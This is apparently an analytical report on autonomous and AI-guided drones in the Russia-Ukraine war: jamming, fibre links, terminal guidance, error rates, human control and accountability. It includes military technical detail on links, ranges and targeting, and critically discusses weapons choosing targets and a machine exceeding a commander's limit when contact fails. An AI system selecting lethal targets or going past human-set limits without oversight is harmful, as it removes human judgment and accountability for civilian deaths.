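Ukraine has also tested a drone that chooses its own targets, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Kramer (2026) interviewed at the end of July, shortly after Zelensky had dismissed him as defence minister. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports that the drone "autonomously chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot" and that Fedorov said it had been tested in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. Ukraine had not yet mass-produced it.

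Fedorov's account is stronger evidence that software chose the targets than the Zaporizhzhia findings are. He had just run the defence ministry and was describing his own country's weapon, so there is little need to infer this from antennas and chips. There is much less evidence on everything else, because the interview doesn't include the drone's name, the number of strikes, the types of target or the results. Fedorov also had reasons to present the weapon favourably. He was defending his programme, and he named the weapon among the technologies he might work on if he moved to a private company.

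Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Crimean tests, but this is weak evidence that nobody died, because independent investigators have little access to occupied Crimea and a drone without a link sends no video of what it hits. Crimea has towns and civilian traffic, so a Ukrainian drone there would need to tell military objects from civilian ones, as a Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would. Nobody has published evidence that the Ukrainian drones can do this.

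Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that on the front near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, ten drones switched to a "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The claim became public in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If it is true, Ukraine killed people with self-targeting drones two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. But the evidence is weaker than in the Zaporizhzhia case, because the claim comes from one man in the industry and outsiders have not examined any wreckage, code or video. In his account the drones cut their own link, so jamming may not have disconnected them.

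Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that select and engage targets without a human. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits using AI in the final stage of an interception. This can't be a general ban on terminal guidance, because thousands of Ukrainian drones were already using it. The tests in Crimea are consistent with the official position only if testing a weapon in real strikes does not count as fielding it.

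Ukraine may also have considered much larger attacks. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) summarises an article in The Atlantic about a plan to ground flights around Moscow and put pressure on elites close to the Kremlin. Two anonymous sources said that the drones could identify targets despite jamming. Preparations reportedly stopped in July 2026. An official in Zelensky's office denied that the project had existed, so the story can't count as evidence that Ukraine had or used the drones.

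The Bumblebee, a drone already in service, is hard to classify. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded its maker, Swift Beat, which has since become Perennial Autonomy and also makes the Hornet. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") summarises how soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described the Bumblebee's functions in March 2026. They said its software can use a database of targets to distinguish a particular one, lock onto it and steer the drone to impact. The drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

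"Without a pilot" does not specify whether a person chooses the target. A pilot may approve the target and let the drone fly the rest of the way, which would make the Bumblebee a more capable version of the drones with terminal guidance already common in Ukraine. Or the drone may search, match an object to its database and attack with nobody watching. The description shows that it has target recognition and terminal guidance. Choosing its own targets may require only a rule that connects the two, so the Bumblebee could probably do it, but no one has shown that Ukrainian units use it that way.

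### How often the software is wrong

Neither army has published an error rate for onboard target selection, and no independent test of these drones appears to be public. The best evidence is indirect. By March 2025 Ukrainian commanders could have combined target recognition with autonomous flight, but they did not let drones attack that way. According to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, people in several branches of the armed forces said the number of mistakes and false positives was still "way too high". The technology has improved since then, but nobody outside the programmes can tell by how much.

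Molfar argues that even with a hypothetical error rate of 25%, Russia could launch enough drones to make up for the mistakes. This is correct for an attacker interested only in hits, because 750 of every 1,000 drones would still choose correctly. But the other 250 would also explode somewhere, and launching twice as many drones would double that number.

A single percentage would be misleading in any case, because the share of wrong attacks depends on the mix of military and civilian objects in view. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises 90% of military trucks and wrongly accepts 5% of civilian ones. On a track near the front with ten military trucks and two civilian ones, it would on average accept nine military trucks and 0.1 civilian ones, so about 1% of the trucks it accepted would be civilian. On a highway with ten military trucks and 200 civilian ones, the same software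 would on average accept nine military trucks and ten civilian ones, so more than half of the trucks it accepted would be civilian.

A developer could therefore report excellent results from the front for a drone that is unusable in a city. Performance also depends on the training images. If Kushnikov is right that Russia trained the Molniya's software in virtual reality, its results in a simulator may be a poor guide to how it performs on a real street with smoke, parked cars and people.

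The armies that launch these drones may not know the error rate either. A pilot's video shows what an FPV drone was approaching, even when the last seconds are missing. A Molniya without an antenna sends nothing back, so its crew has to learn what it hit from another drone, satellite pictures or Ukrainian news reports. Small Wars Journal notes that the lack of operator logs and video also makes it harder to investigate whether an attack was lawful. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned what they did partly because some of the drones failed to explode.

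## Did jamming cause the move to autonomy?

By the end of 2026, both armies in Ukraine had drones that could finish an attack without a pilot, and each had probably tried some that chose their own targets. Jamming had spread over the same years, but showing that it caused the change is harder, because armies had other reasons to automate and other ways to get past a jammer.

### Who thinks autonomy is unavoidable

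Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, argued that autonomy is necessary in an April 2026 episode of the technology podcast Latent Space, *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*. He said a fully autonomous drone is not vulnerable to jamming, doesn't lose contact behind a hill and doesn't panic when a shell lands nearby. If Russia fielded such systems first and could act a thousand times faster, he argued, Ukraine would have to catch up. He thinks developers should consider safety but not let it slow them down, because people who have been killed can't think about the ethics of war. He also expects that within five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons without AI, because they will be more likely to hit the wrong target.

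The company's communications director, Maksym Savanevskyi, gave LB.ua an interview in October under the headline "Development can no longer be stopped". That month Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported President Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, is sceptical of much of this technology, but UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes him as saying that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

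Azhnyuk's argument about a faster enemy would apply even if every radio link worked. It concerns an arms race, in which his company has a commercial interest. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose brigade has flown drones with The Fourth Law's module since March 2025, makes a narrower claim that does depend on jamming. UNITED24 Media quotes him as saying that the module "helps us overcome electronic warfare". But the module provides terminal guidance, so his experience doesn't show that the drone also needs to choose the target.

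Ihor Shutyi, the Ukrainian electronic warfare officer, watched jamming lose its effect and expects a different outcome. As Euromaidan Press summarises his forecast, Russia will eventually replace its mixture of FPV drones with standard fibre-optic models that have ranges of 5 to 30 km, because factories can produce them easily and crews won't have to learn several control systems. Volodymyr Zinovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, also considers fibre drones simpler to make, because they need no radio modules or antennas, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). On this view, jamming leads to drones that people still control, through a cable.

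People who want new international rules treat autonomy as something governments can still decide on. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, urges governments to "act decisively" before many more people die. Overton (2026), in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, warns that armies are relying more on targeting systems that are becoming harder to understand. There is a good argument that autonomy is a choice. When jamming cuts off a drone's messages, the drone attacks only if someone has programmed it to, and they could program it to turn back instead. Ukraine's defence ministry, whose forces face some of the densest jamming anywhere, still requires a person to verify the target, UNITED24 Media reports.

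An army that turns back from autonomy gives up an advantage, and the other side may not do the same. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives "will completely push aside human targeting". This could happen even if autonomy is a choice, because most armies may choose the same way.

Some people also doubt that an army should want full autonomy. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones into use in Ukraine"), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, Valle (2026) accepts that jamming is driving the use of AI but calls full autonomy "hardly desirable" militarily. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned in September 2026 about losing control over military AI, according to 24 Kanal.

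One practical objection to self-targeting drones is waste. Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which ten of them hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. If each soldier and the truck took one drone, about seven drones hit nothing that the crews later found. Jajcay's team, which used piloted FPV drones, hit its intended target on 43% of sorties. One attack can't establish a hit rate, but this one doesn't support the idea that software already outperforms pilots.

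Friendly fire is another risk. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", which is useful only where no friendly soldiers are present. Both armies drive Soviet-designed armour and civilian pickups, so recognising the type of vehicle doesn't establish which side it belongs to.

### What the armies did when their links failed

When jamming improved, the armies usually tried another communications link before turning to autonomy, so jamming did not leave autonomy as the only option.

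| Drones that lost their links | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drones, as Russian jammers spread in 2022 and 2023 | Different radios and bands | Terminal guidance, demonstrated in March 2024, then fibre |
| Russian FPV drones, after Ukrainian vehicles got jammers in early 2024 | More radio bands | Fibre, in quantity from August 2024 |
| Russian long-range drones, after SpaceX cut off their terminals in February 2026 | More mesh modems | Self-targeting Molniyas, in tests from May 2026 |
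| Russian Gerans over Kyiv, under jamming of both navigation and control in late 2026 | Jam-resistant antennas and mesh modems | Autonomous guidance, probably navigation by camera |

This order might suggest that armies prefer to keep a person connected to the drone, or it may only reflect which technology was ready first. Ukrainian developers began working on AI to counter jamming in mid-2023, according to Trench Art (2026), a newsletter on the war. Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* dates the first experimental fibre drones to late 2023. Fibre drones started later but were the first to reach the front in large numbers.

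Azhnyuk attributes the slow progress of software to the "long tail of edge cases", the many rare situations that a million drones will encounter but a prototype won't. In July 2025, the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* quoted him as expecting "singular demos" of full autonomy by the end of that year. An army that wanted autonomous drones in 2024 would have had to buy something else while the software was being developed.

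Several events are hard to explain if jamming was the cause. Russia put terminal guidance on the Lancet in the second half of 2023, when the infantry in Shutyi's brigade still saw no use for jammers. The small jammers that spread in 2024 came too late to be the reason, although Ukraine already had larger ones in 2023 and one brigade doesn't represent the whole front. Russia also had V2U drones with powerful onboard computers in 2025, months before it lost Starlink. That loss may have hastened the Molniya tests, but it can't have started the programme.

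Jamming is an even less likely explanation for the attack near Bakhmut. UNITED24 Media reports that human operators later flew other drones into the area to see what the ten had hit. Pilots could therefore get a working camera feed there, at least at the height needed for inspection. The attackers seem to have cut the link to test the weapon or to avoid having to fly the drones themselves.

### What happened where fibre was plentiful

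Fibre-optic control is a better test, because it removes the problem of jamming but not most of the other reasons for autonomy. If jamming were the main cause, armies with plenty of fibre should have lost interest in guidance software.

The Institute for the Study of War found that by June 2025 both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones instead of AI drones. This probably delayed terminal guidance on short-range drones by some months.

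The pattern doesn't hold in 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through central contracts in 2025, and more than 92% of that number in under four months of 2026. Deliveries rose from 31,000 a month to at least 86,000, yet guidance software also spread quickly in 2026. Russia had fibre earlier and in greater quantity, and it kept developing AI too. ISW describes some Russian developers fitting fibre to cheap drones while others tested AI that lets one operator control several FPV drones.

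The rise in deliveries doesn't prove that units had as much fibre as they wanted. In January 2026 a Ukrainian crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that there were few truly reliable fibre drones on the market and "always a queue for them". The deliveries up to April also came partly from contracts that manufacturers had signed before prices jumped, so they are weak evidence of what the army would buy at the new prices. In May, when Dmytro Zhluktenko reported that crews were using fibre less, DroneXL concluded that the price was "pricing Ukraine out of its own counter to jamming".

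If fibre and software are substitutes, expensive fibre should push buyers toward software. There is some sign of this. In August, Zhluktenko said that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can complete an attack after losing contact, according to 24 Kanal. But Oleksiy Babenko, whose company builds drones with The Fourth Law's module, reacted to the price rise by recommending a different communications link, Starlink. He said on Militarnyi's livestream that a Starlink terminal cost about 18,000 hryvnias, while the fibre for 35 km cost about 30,000.

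Comparing orders for guidance modules from units that have a lot of fibre with orders from units that have little would settle the question, but neither army has published this data. Public evidence suggests that fibre replaced software for a while on some short-range drones, and that demand for software then grew anyway. This is consistent with Azhnyuk's remark that fibre makes the link more resilient, whereas "AI replaces a human". Because the two do different things, a buyer may want both.

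### How the pressure changes with distance

The alternatives to autonomy become weaker as the target gets farther away.

| Distance to the target | Links that can keep a person in contact | What can end the contact |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 km | Fibre, or radio with a relay | A snapped fibre; a strong jammer near the target |
| 20 to 50 km | Fibre with a smaller warhead, relays, satellite | Weight and price of fibre; jamming; loss of the relay |
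| 50 to 175 km | Mesh radio, satellite | Jamming at the drone; loss of relays; a supplier's decision |
| Beyond 175 km | Mainly satellite | A decision by the supplier or its government |

Azhnyuk puts the comfortable limit for fibre lower than the record flights suggest. A 20 km spool requires a drone with 15-inch propellers, which can then carry only one or two kilograms of explosives. He considers 30 km "probably max" and 40 km very problematic. But many Ukrainian hits are 30 to 40 km away, and buyers ignore an FPV drone that can't fly at least 20 to 25 km. Fibre therefore works best at shorter distances than crews increasingly want to fly.

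Planners can choose a fixed target such as a refinery before launch, so distance alone doesn't create a need for onboard target selection. The pressure to let software choose is greatest for moving targets that are too far away for any dependable link.

Ukraine's Hornets come close to this situation. Trench Art reports that Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps launches so many that they sometimes cross paths while hunting supply trucks as far as 100 miles (160 km) behind the front. But Hornets can use Starlink, so a person may still be watching. The disruption of fast-moving Starshield terminals in October 2026, which involved no jammer, gave Ukrainian commanders a reason to want a drone that could operate without a Starshield terminal.

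Distance doesn't explain the choice of autonomy for the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July, since the city was well within range of Russia's mesh links. Price is a better explanation. The Chinese mesh modem costs more than three times as much as a Molniya, and 30 km of fibre probably costs more than a Jetson computer. Because the drone destroys whatever it carries, software may have been the cheapest option. It also let the drone approach without transmitting.

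### What would remain if jamming ended

Azhnyuk, who sells drone autonomy, claims that full autonomy would make an FPV drone 10,000 times more capable. He multiplies three gains: a hundred times as many people could use it, ten times as many missions would succeed, and each drone would be worth ten times as much because it could drop bombs and return. These numbers are inflated. Success can't increase tenfold for a pilot who already succeeds more than 10% of the time, and one of Azhnyuk's customers went from 20% to 71% with terminal guidance alone. Only the gain in success has anything to do with jamming. The other two come from easier training and from reusing the aircraft, and a bomber with a human pilot can also return.

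Even the gain in success comes partly from solving problems other than jamming. A drone loses contact with its operator when it descends below the radio horizon. By the horizon formula, with the operator's antenna at 2 metres and perfectly flat ground, this happens below about 34 metres for a drone 30 km away and below about 69 metres for one 40 km away, even with no jammer. Azhnyuk says his company's first product solved this problem, among others. Crews who attack at these distances would want terminal guidance even without electronic warfare, unless they had a relay or fibre.

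Without jamming, there would still be a shortage of pilots. Azhnyuk says that learning to fly an FPV drone takes a couple of months. ISW reports that a source in Russia's defence industry told the state news agency TASS that AI would shorten training by one to two months. CSIS found that Ukraine is developing AI-driven systems to reduce its soldiers' direct involvement in combat, which it would want even if its enemy had no jammers.

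It is less clear that pilot time is scarce. Azhnyuk says Ukraine's public target for 2026 was 7 million FPV drones, or about 19,000 a day. If each flight takes 30 minutes, 2,400 pilots flying four hours a day could use them all. But crews spend much of the day waiting, moving and hiding, so the army needs many more people than this. An army could meet steady demand by adding pilots, but one pilot per drone becomes impractical when a commander wants hundreds in the air at once.

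Speed matters mostly in the air. A Fourth Law interceptor reaches 326 km/h and a Shahed cruises at about 220 km/h. Head-on, they close at about 150 metres a second, so a video delay of a tenth of a second puts the target 15 metres from where the pilot sees it. In a chase from behind, the error is only 3 metres. Software that steers the interceptor over the last stretch helps in both cases, but neither requires the software to pick the target. A pilot attacking a truck at 25 metres per second has even less need to decide faster.

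Without jamming, cost would favour the human operator again, since an ordinary analogue radio is cheap. Much of jamming's influence comes through price, because it makes the cheap link unreliable and armies then compare expensive links with inexpensive software. Even without jamming, autonomy would still be useful for keeping radio silence as long as the enemy has receivers that detect drones and locate their pilots. Fibre provides nearly the same silence at short range, so this advantage matters most on long flights.

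Most of these causes lead only to better navigation or terminal guidance. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and a constant link") similarly reported in September that AI helps drones to navigate, recognise targets and correct their route under jamming, but can't yet fully replace the operator. The exception among these causes is the wish to have one person launch many drones. Azhnyuk gives the example of a single AI controlling hundreds of fibre-optic drones in place of a hundred operators. Jamming couldn't affect those drones' links. But if a hundred of them reached their targets within the same minute, one person checking every target would have an average of 0.6 seconds for each.

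## What each choice leaves to the human operator

How an army gets a drone past a jammer affects what the operator can still see and decide near the end of an attack, and what evidence remains afterwards.

### A truck beside houses

Suppose the jammed target in the worked example is a military truck parked beside a row of houses. The operator is 10 km away, a 10-watt jammer protects the truck, and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, so it arrives 400 seconds after launch. During the flight, a civilian leaves one of the houses and walks toward the truck.

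| How the drone attacks | Who identifies the truck | Last human decision | Can anyone call off the attack if a civilian appears? | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain radio | The pilot, or a scouting crew beforehand | 96 s before impact | Until 96 s before impact | Video until contact ends, possibly longer |
| Relay | The pilot | 25 s before impact | Until 25 s before impact | Video of most of the approach |
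| Optical fibre | The pilot | At impact | Until impact | Video of the whole attack |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot, when locking on | At lock, about 40 s before impact at 1 km | Not after the link fails | Video of the lock, possibly more |
| Relay and terminal guidance | The pilot, when locking on | Lock at 40 s, recall until 25 s | Until 25 s before impact | Video of the lock and at least the next 15 s |
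| Onboard target selection | Software | At launch, 400 s or more before impact | No | Orders and settings, and any wreckage |

A drone with plain radio and no guidance software has nothing to steer it in the last 96 seconds. It will probably miss the truck, and it may come down on one of the houses.

The 40-second figure for terminal guidance applies only if the link lasts until the drone is 1 km from the truck. In this example plain radio fails sooner, so the pilot would have to lock on from at least 2.4 km away, 96 seconds before impact. A weaker jammer or a relay would let the pilot wait until 1 km to lock on. With the relay, the pilot would have 15 seconds after locking on to cancel the attack, if the designers have made cancelling possible.

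Video may keep working after the command link fails. A pilot who locked on early over plain radio could then watch the civilian reach the truck but be unable to turn the drone away, and the army would have a complete recording of the attack.

With onboard target selection, a person may have chosen the village and put military trucks on the target list, but no person has chosen which truck to attack. If planners had loaded a picture of a particular truck, the attack would resemble terminal guidance with a lock 400 seconds before impact.

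### What the pilot can see in the time left

Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 metres in 25 seconds, 56 metres in 40 seconds and 134 metres in 96 seconds. To be sure that nobody on foot could reach the truck before impact, the pilot would have to check everything within that distance of the truck when making the last decision. A pilot who makes that decision at launch would have to check everything within 560 metres, an area of about a square kilometre, including the inside of every house.

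Deciding later therefore leaves much less to check, but it helps only if the camera can show a person by then. Suppose a pilot notices a standing adult once the figure is four pixels tall. The cheap camera in the earlier example, with its 90-degree view, would show the civilian at that size from about 145 metres, six seconds before impact. A lens with a 30-degree view would do so from about 540 metres, 21 seconds before impact, but in both cases the relay link has already failed.

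The recall option in the combined arrangement is therefore useful mainly when someone else can warn the pilot, such as the crew of a second drone watching the street from above. Without a second view, the pilot has 15 more seconds to stop the attack but may see no reason to do so.

Optical fibre lets the pilot use the last seconds too, though six seconds may not be enough. The American crew that steered its missile away from an apparent church in 1999 took nine seconds after the picture cleared. A fibre pilot with the narrower lens would have 21 seconds. So the amount of control fibre preserves near houses depends partly on the camera, and an army that buys the cheapest one gives up much of the benefit.

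### Contact without control

A person who can stop an attack may still have little real control over it. Crews of automated air defences have been in this position for decades, and some have shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined several of these shootdowns. As designers automated more of the work, crews went from operating the weapon to monitoring it. Monitoring is dull when everything works, so attention slips. When something goes wrong, the crew may have only seconds to find a mistake in a process it has not been following.

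During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the Patriot system's 11 engagements were American batteries shooting down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, using criteria based on the many types of such missiles worldwide rather than on the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's defence ministry found that Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The US Army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but it kept expecting a technical fix and did not explain the weakness to the crews. It had also cut their training because it was so confident in the automatic mode.

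In January 2020 an Iranian crew near Tehran had about ten seconds to interpret its radar data before it shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. According to the Iranian account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and tried to get permission to fire, but could not reach a superior because of jamming or heavy network traffic. It suits Iran to put most of the blame on one operator, but if the account is accurate, the crew had full control of its missile and no contact with the superiors who might have stopped the launch.

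Distrusting or misreading a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, four minutes after it appeared on the ship's radar. The cruiser's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number without the captain realising, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and held fire.

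Bode and Watts conclude that an operator must not only be able to abort, but also understand the situation, how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, and be able to question the system's choice. A pilot using terminal guidance may not meet these conditions even with a perfect link. A day's training is enough to learn which switch to flip, but perhaps not to learn what the tracker will do if a civilian van pulls up beside the target truck.

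An air defence crew that hesitates may die, whereas a drone pilot who hesitates usually loses only a cheap drone. Bode and Watts also chose cases that ended in disaster, so their study can't show how often a crew noticed the software's mistake and prevented one. They favour a new treaty and published the study with the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

However, jamming puts drone pilots under time pressure. In the combined arrangement, the truck comes within lock range 40 seconds before impact, and the link fails 15 seconds later. The pilot therefore has 15 seconds to decide, which is much closer to the ten seconds the Iranian crew had than to the Patriot crew's minute. A pilot who waits for a better look may lose the chance to attack, so pilots are tempted to lock on before checking the target carefully.

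An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that human control can be an illusion and that some weapons work better without a human in the loop. One of its examples is a ship's defences against attacks that arrive too fast for a person to respond. This is a good argument for that kind of weapon, but the truck is not moving, and the pilot has to hurry only because the link is about to fail. A fibre link would remove most of that pressure.

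### Piloted attacks on civilians in Kherson

People can also attack the wrong target without any automation. Madison and colleagues cite the 2015 American bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. US forces mistook the hospital for a Taliban target because of inadequate intelligence and poor communication. The attacks in Ukraine's Kherson region were worse, because Russian drone pilots could see that they were attacking civilians.

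The evidence comes from the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025). From July 2024, Russian drone crews attacked people on the opposite bank of the Dnipro River as they walked, cycled, waited for buses or drove to work. The crews mostly used commercial quadcopters that dropped explosives and flew back for reuse. The Commission interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and worked out where 124 of them took place. In the cases it investigated, it found no soldiers or military equipment at the scene. Some pilots hit ambulances. Others waited to release the explosive until a car had stopped and its passengers were opening the doors.

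Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured in these attacks between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians and, because the attacks were widespread and systematic, murder as a crime against humanity. In September 2025, the United Nations' *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* reported similar attacks along more than 300 km of the river. The Commission's October 2025 *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* found that the Russian authorities had coordinated such attacks to drive civilians from their homes. Russia has accused Ukraine of attacking civilians with drones in the same region, but did not cooperate with the Commission, which could not corroborate the claims.

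These pilots had live video, time to follow their victims and the ability to stop, which by the standards in the table is about as much control as a drone operator can have. Human control allows a person to obey the law but doesn't ensure that they will.

The Commission found that the attacks followed an organisational policy, and an army with such a policy would also choose what its software attacks. A drone that recognised only military vehicles would not have chased a cyclist, but the army could program it to attack other targets too. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units announced that any vehicle in a "red zone" covering part of Kherson was a legitimate target. A programmer could easily turn that into a rule for a drone, and the army would no longer need pilots willing to carry out such attacks.

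The pilots' control did make the crimes easier to prove. The same Telegram channels published hundreds of videos from the attacking drones, and the Commission used them to show that the pilots could see their victims were civilians. The Commission also identified some of the drone units and commanders. Investigators had this footage because the attackers' side was proud enough to publish it, which a more discreet army would not do.

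Convicting the individual who flew the drone is much harder. *Ukraine*, an article from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, describes the Kherson region's first conviction of a Russian drone operator. In June 2025 a court sentenced Stepan Suminin, a 22-year-old corporal, in absentia to 12 years for dropping a grenade near a couple in a village in May 2023 and badly wounding the husband. Prosecutors had testimony and munition fragments, but they connected Suminin to the attack through messages in which he told his brother about it. When his brother asked whether the victims were civilians, Suminin replied that "any male person is a target".

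At the time, Ukrainian authorities had opened 3,339 criminal proceedings over drone attacks in the region, and this was the only conviction of an operator. A local prosecutor told IWPR that operators are extremely hard to identify because they may be 5 to 15 km from the victim. A human pilot can be held responsible for an attack, but prosecutors rarely identify the pilot.

### Control through limits set in advance

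Some researchers think people can exercise enough control before launch, by limiting where a weapon may attack, for how long, and which kinds of target it may strike. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of "last mile" autonomy that depend on such planning. In one, the weapon selects the final target within narrow settings that people have chosen, as some anti-ship missiles do when they pick one vessel from a group. In the other, software takes over only after the weapon loses its link. Wood and colleagues argue that this lets people plan ethically and legally for lost contact. They think the remaining problems mostly concern reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes.

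A limit on area can prevent many of these mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the software wrongly classifies 5% of civilian vehicles as military. The crew confines the drone to a 200-metre square around the truck, and two civilian vehicles are also in that square. The chance that the software would misclassify at least one of them is about 10% (1 − 0.95²). A square 1 km across has 25 times the area. At the same density of vehicles, it would contain 50 civilian ones, and the chance would rise to 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

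The civilian walking toward the truck gets much less protection. The drone may stay inside its square, attack within its time limit, correctly identify a military truck, and still kill the person beside it. A shorter time limit would make the crew's information more recent, but even a direct flight takes 400 seconds. The crew would have to decide at launch that the attack was lawful no matter who was near the truck when the drone arrived. They could reasonably decide this for a forest track that civilians fled long ago, but hardly for a street where people still live.

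Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make a similar objection to a Dutch approach that relies on control before deployment. They call the approach "deeply problematic", especially if civilians are present, because no human restrains the weapon afterwards. But they also oppose a single strict rule for every weapon, since milder control may be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles. Their *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* discusses Article 36's standard of control over individual attacks. Limits on area, time and target type also fall short of that standard, because the crew doesn't know which attack it is authorising.

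Madison and colleagues draw on a framework that counts defined targets and restrictions as one part of human control. The framework also requires people to understand how a system behaves in its surroundings, to monitor its reliability and to judge whether an attack would be legal. A crew can do some of this before launch, but the crew can't check whether the drone is still working properly after it stops communicating.

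Limits also depend on the software recognising the permitted targets. Wood and colleagues question the training of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose targeting algorithm learned from more than 800,000 images. They point out that this would make less than ten hours of film at 24 images a second. The comparison is a little unfair, because 800,000 carefully chosen images can show far more situations than ten hours of continuous filming. But a commander can't tell from the number of images alone how well the software performs on a street it has never seen, and would need test results from similar places.

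### "Meaningful human command"

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *Meaningful Human Command*, arguing that armed forces should change the standard itself from control to command. They base this on mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army and which many Western forces say they follow. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the required result and the acceptable risks, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Under the proposal, a machine could be the subordinate.

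Jamming is an important part of the case against requiring continuous human supervision. If a person has to watch a machine continuously and be ready to intervene, an enemy can disable the machine by attacking the link, while a machine that already has its instructions can carry on. Constant supervision also sacrifices the speed that made automation attractive. Critics of the requirement argue, too, that "control" poorly describes how armies work, because an officer is responsible for soldiers without directing their every move.

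The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who suggested "advance control directives" for weapons. People would define in advance what a weapon may do in a range of situations, much as patients leave instructions about their medical care in case they can no longer speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues rely more on the machine's ability to infer what the commander would want.

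They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that is taking an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway round.

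Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, and for an ambulance it is, since waiting could kill the patient. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a weapon. The commander had set a limit, and the vehicle exceeded it because the link failed. Suppose an attack drone has orders to stop supplies from reaching the front, but the expected truck has gone and the drone can't receive new instructions. It might select another truck two streets away as a target that would serve the commander's purpose.

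Under the "fail-safe" rule that Paul Scharre described in 2016, a weapon that loses contact is restricted to attacking targets a human has already authorised. In the ambulance example, by contrast, the vehicle may do more after losing contact than before. "Meaningful human command" could be reconciled with Scharre's rule if designers let a machine improvise its route but never choose its target. That would be a sensible use of autonomous navigation, though the machine could not hunt for new targets under jamming.

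This proposal still requires communication, because Hepworth and colleagues want the machine to confirm that it has understood its orders and to discuss its plan with the commander. This is feasible before launch, far from the jammer, but the commander cannot explain a situation that has not arisen yet. The machine is also not fully comparable to a human subordinate, since a soldier who finds children beside the truck can recognise that the order no longer makes sense and refuse to fire. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines cannot share the mutual trust on which mission command relies, and want commanders to have confidence in tested performance instead. No army has published results that would justify such confidence in drones that select targets near civilians.

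### Who answers for an error

Hepworth and colleagues deny that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. There was such a chain in the Zaporizhzhia strike, where people chose the petrol station. They would hold the military unit as a whole accountable, through its rules, training and chain of command. A unit can change its procedures after a mistake, but criminal courts convict individuals and need evidence of what each person knew and intended.

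Suppose the drone hits one of the houses instead of the truck. If it was controlled through a fibre-optic cable, the video would show whether the pilot aimed at the house, failed to see it or lost control at the last moment. With terminal guidance, investigators might have a recording of the pilot marking the truck but nothing to show why the tracker switched to the house. The pilot may have acted carefully, in which case responsibility might lie with a commander who ignored earlier failures or a company that concealed them.

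With onboard target selection, investigators would have to start with the people who approved the software and the launch. They would need to know which objects the drone was allowed to attack, what errors it had made in tests and what the crew knew about the village. Settings that allowed the drone to attack any vehicle could be strong evidence of a crime. If the settings were reasonable and the software classified a roof as a truck, it would be hard to show that anyone had intentionally attacked civilians, although a commander might still have been reckless or failed to take proper precautions.

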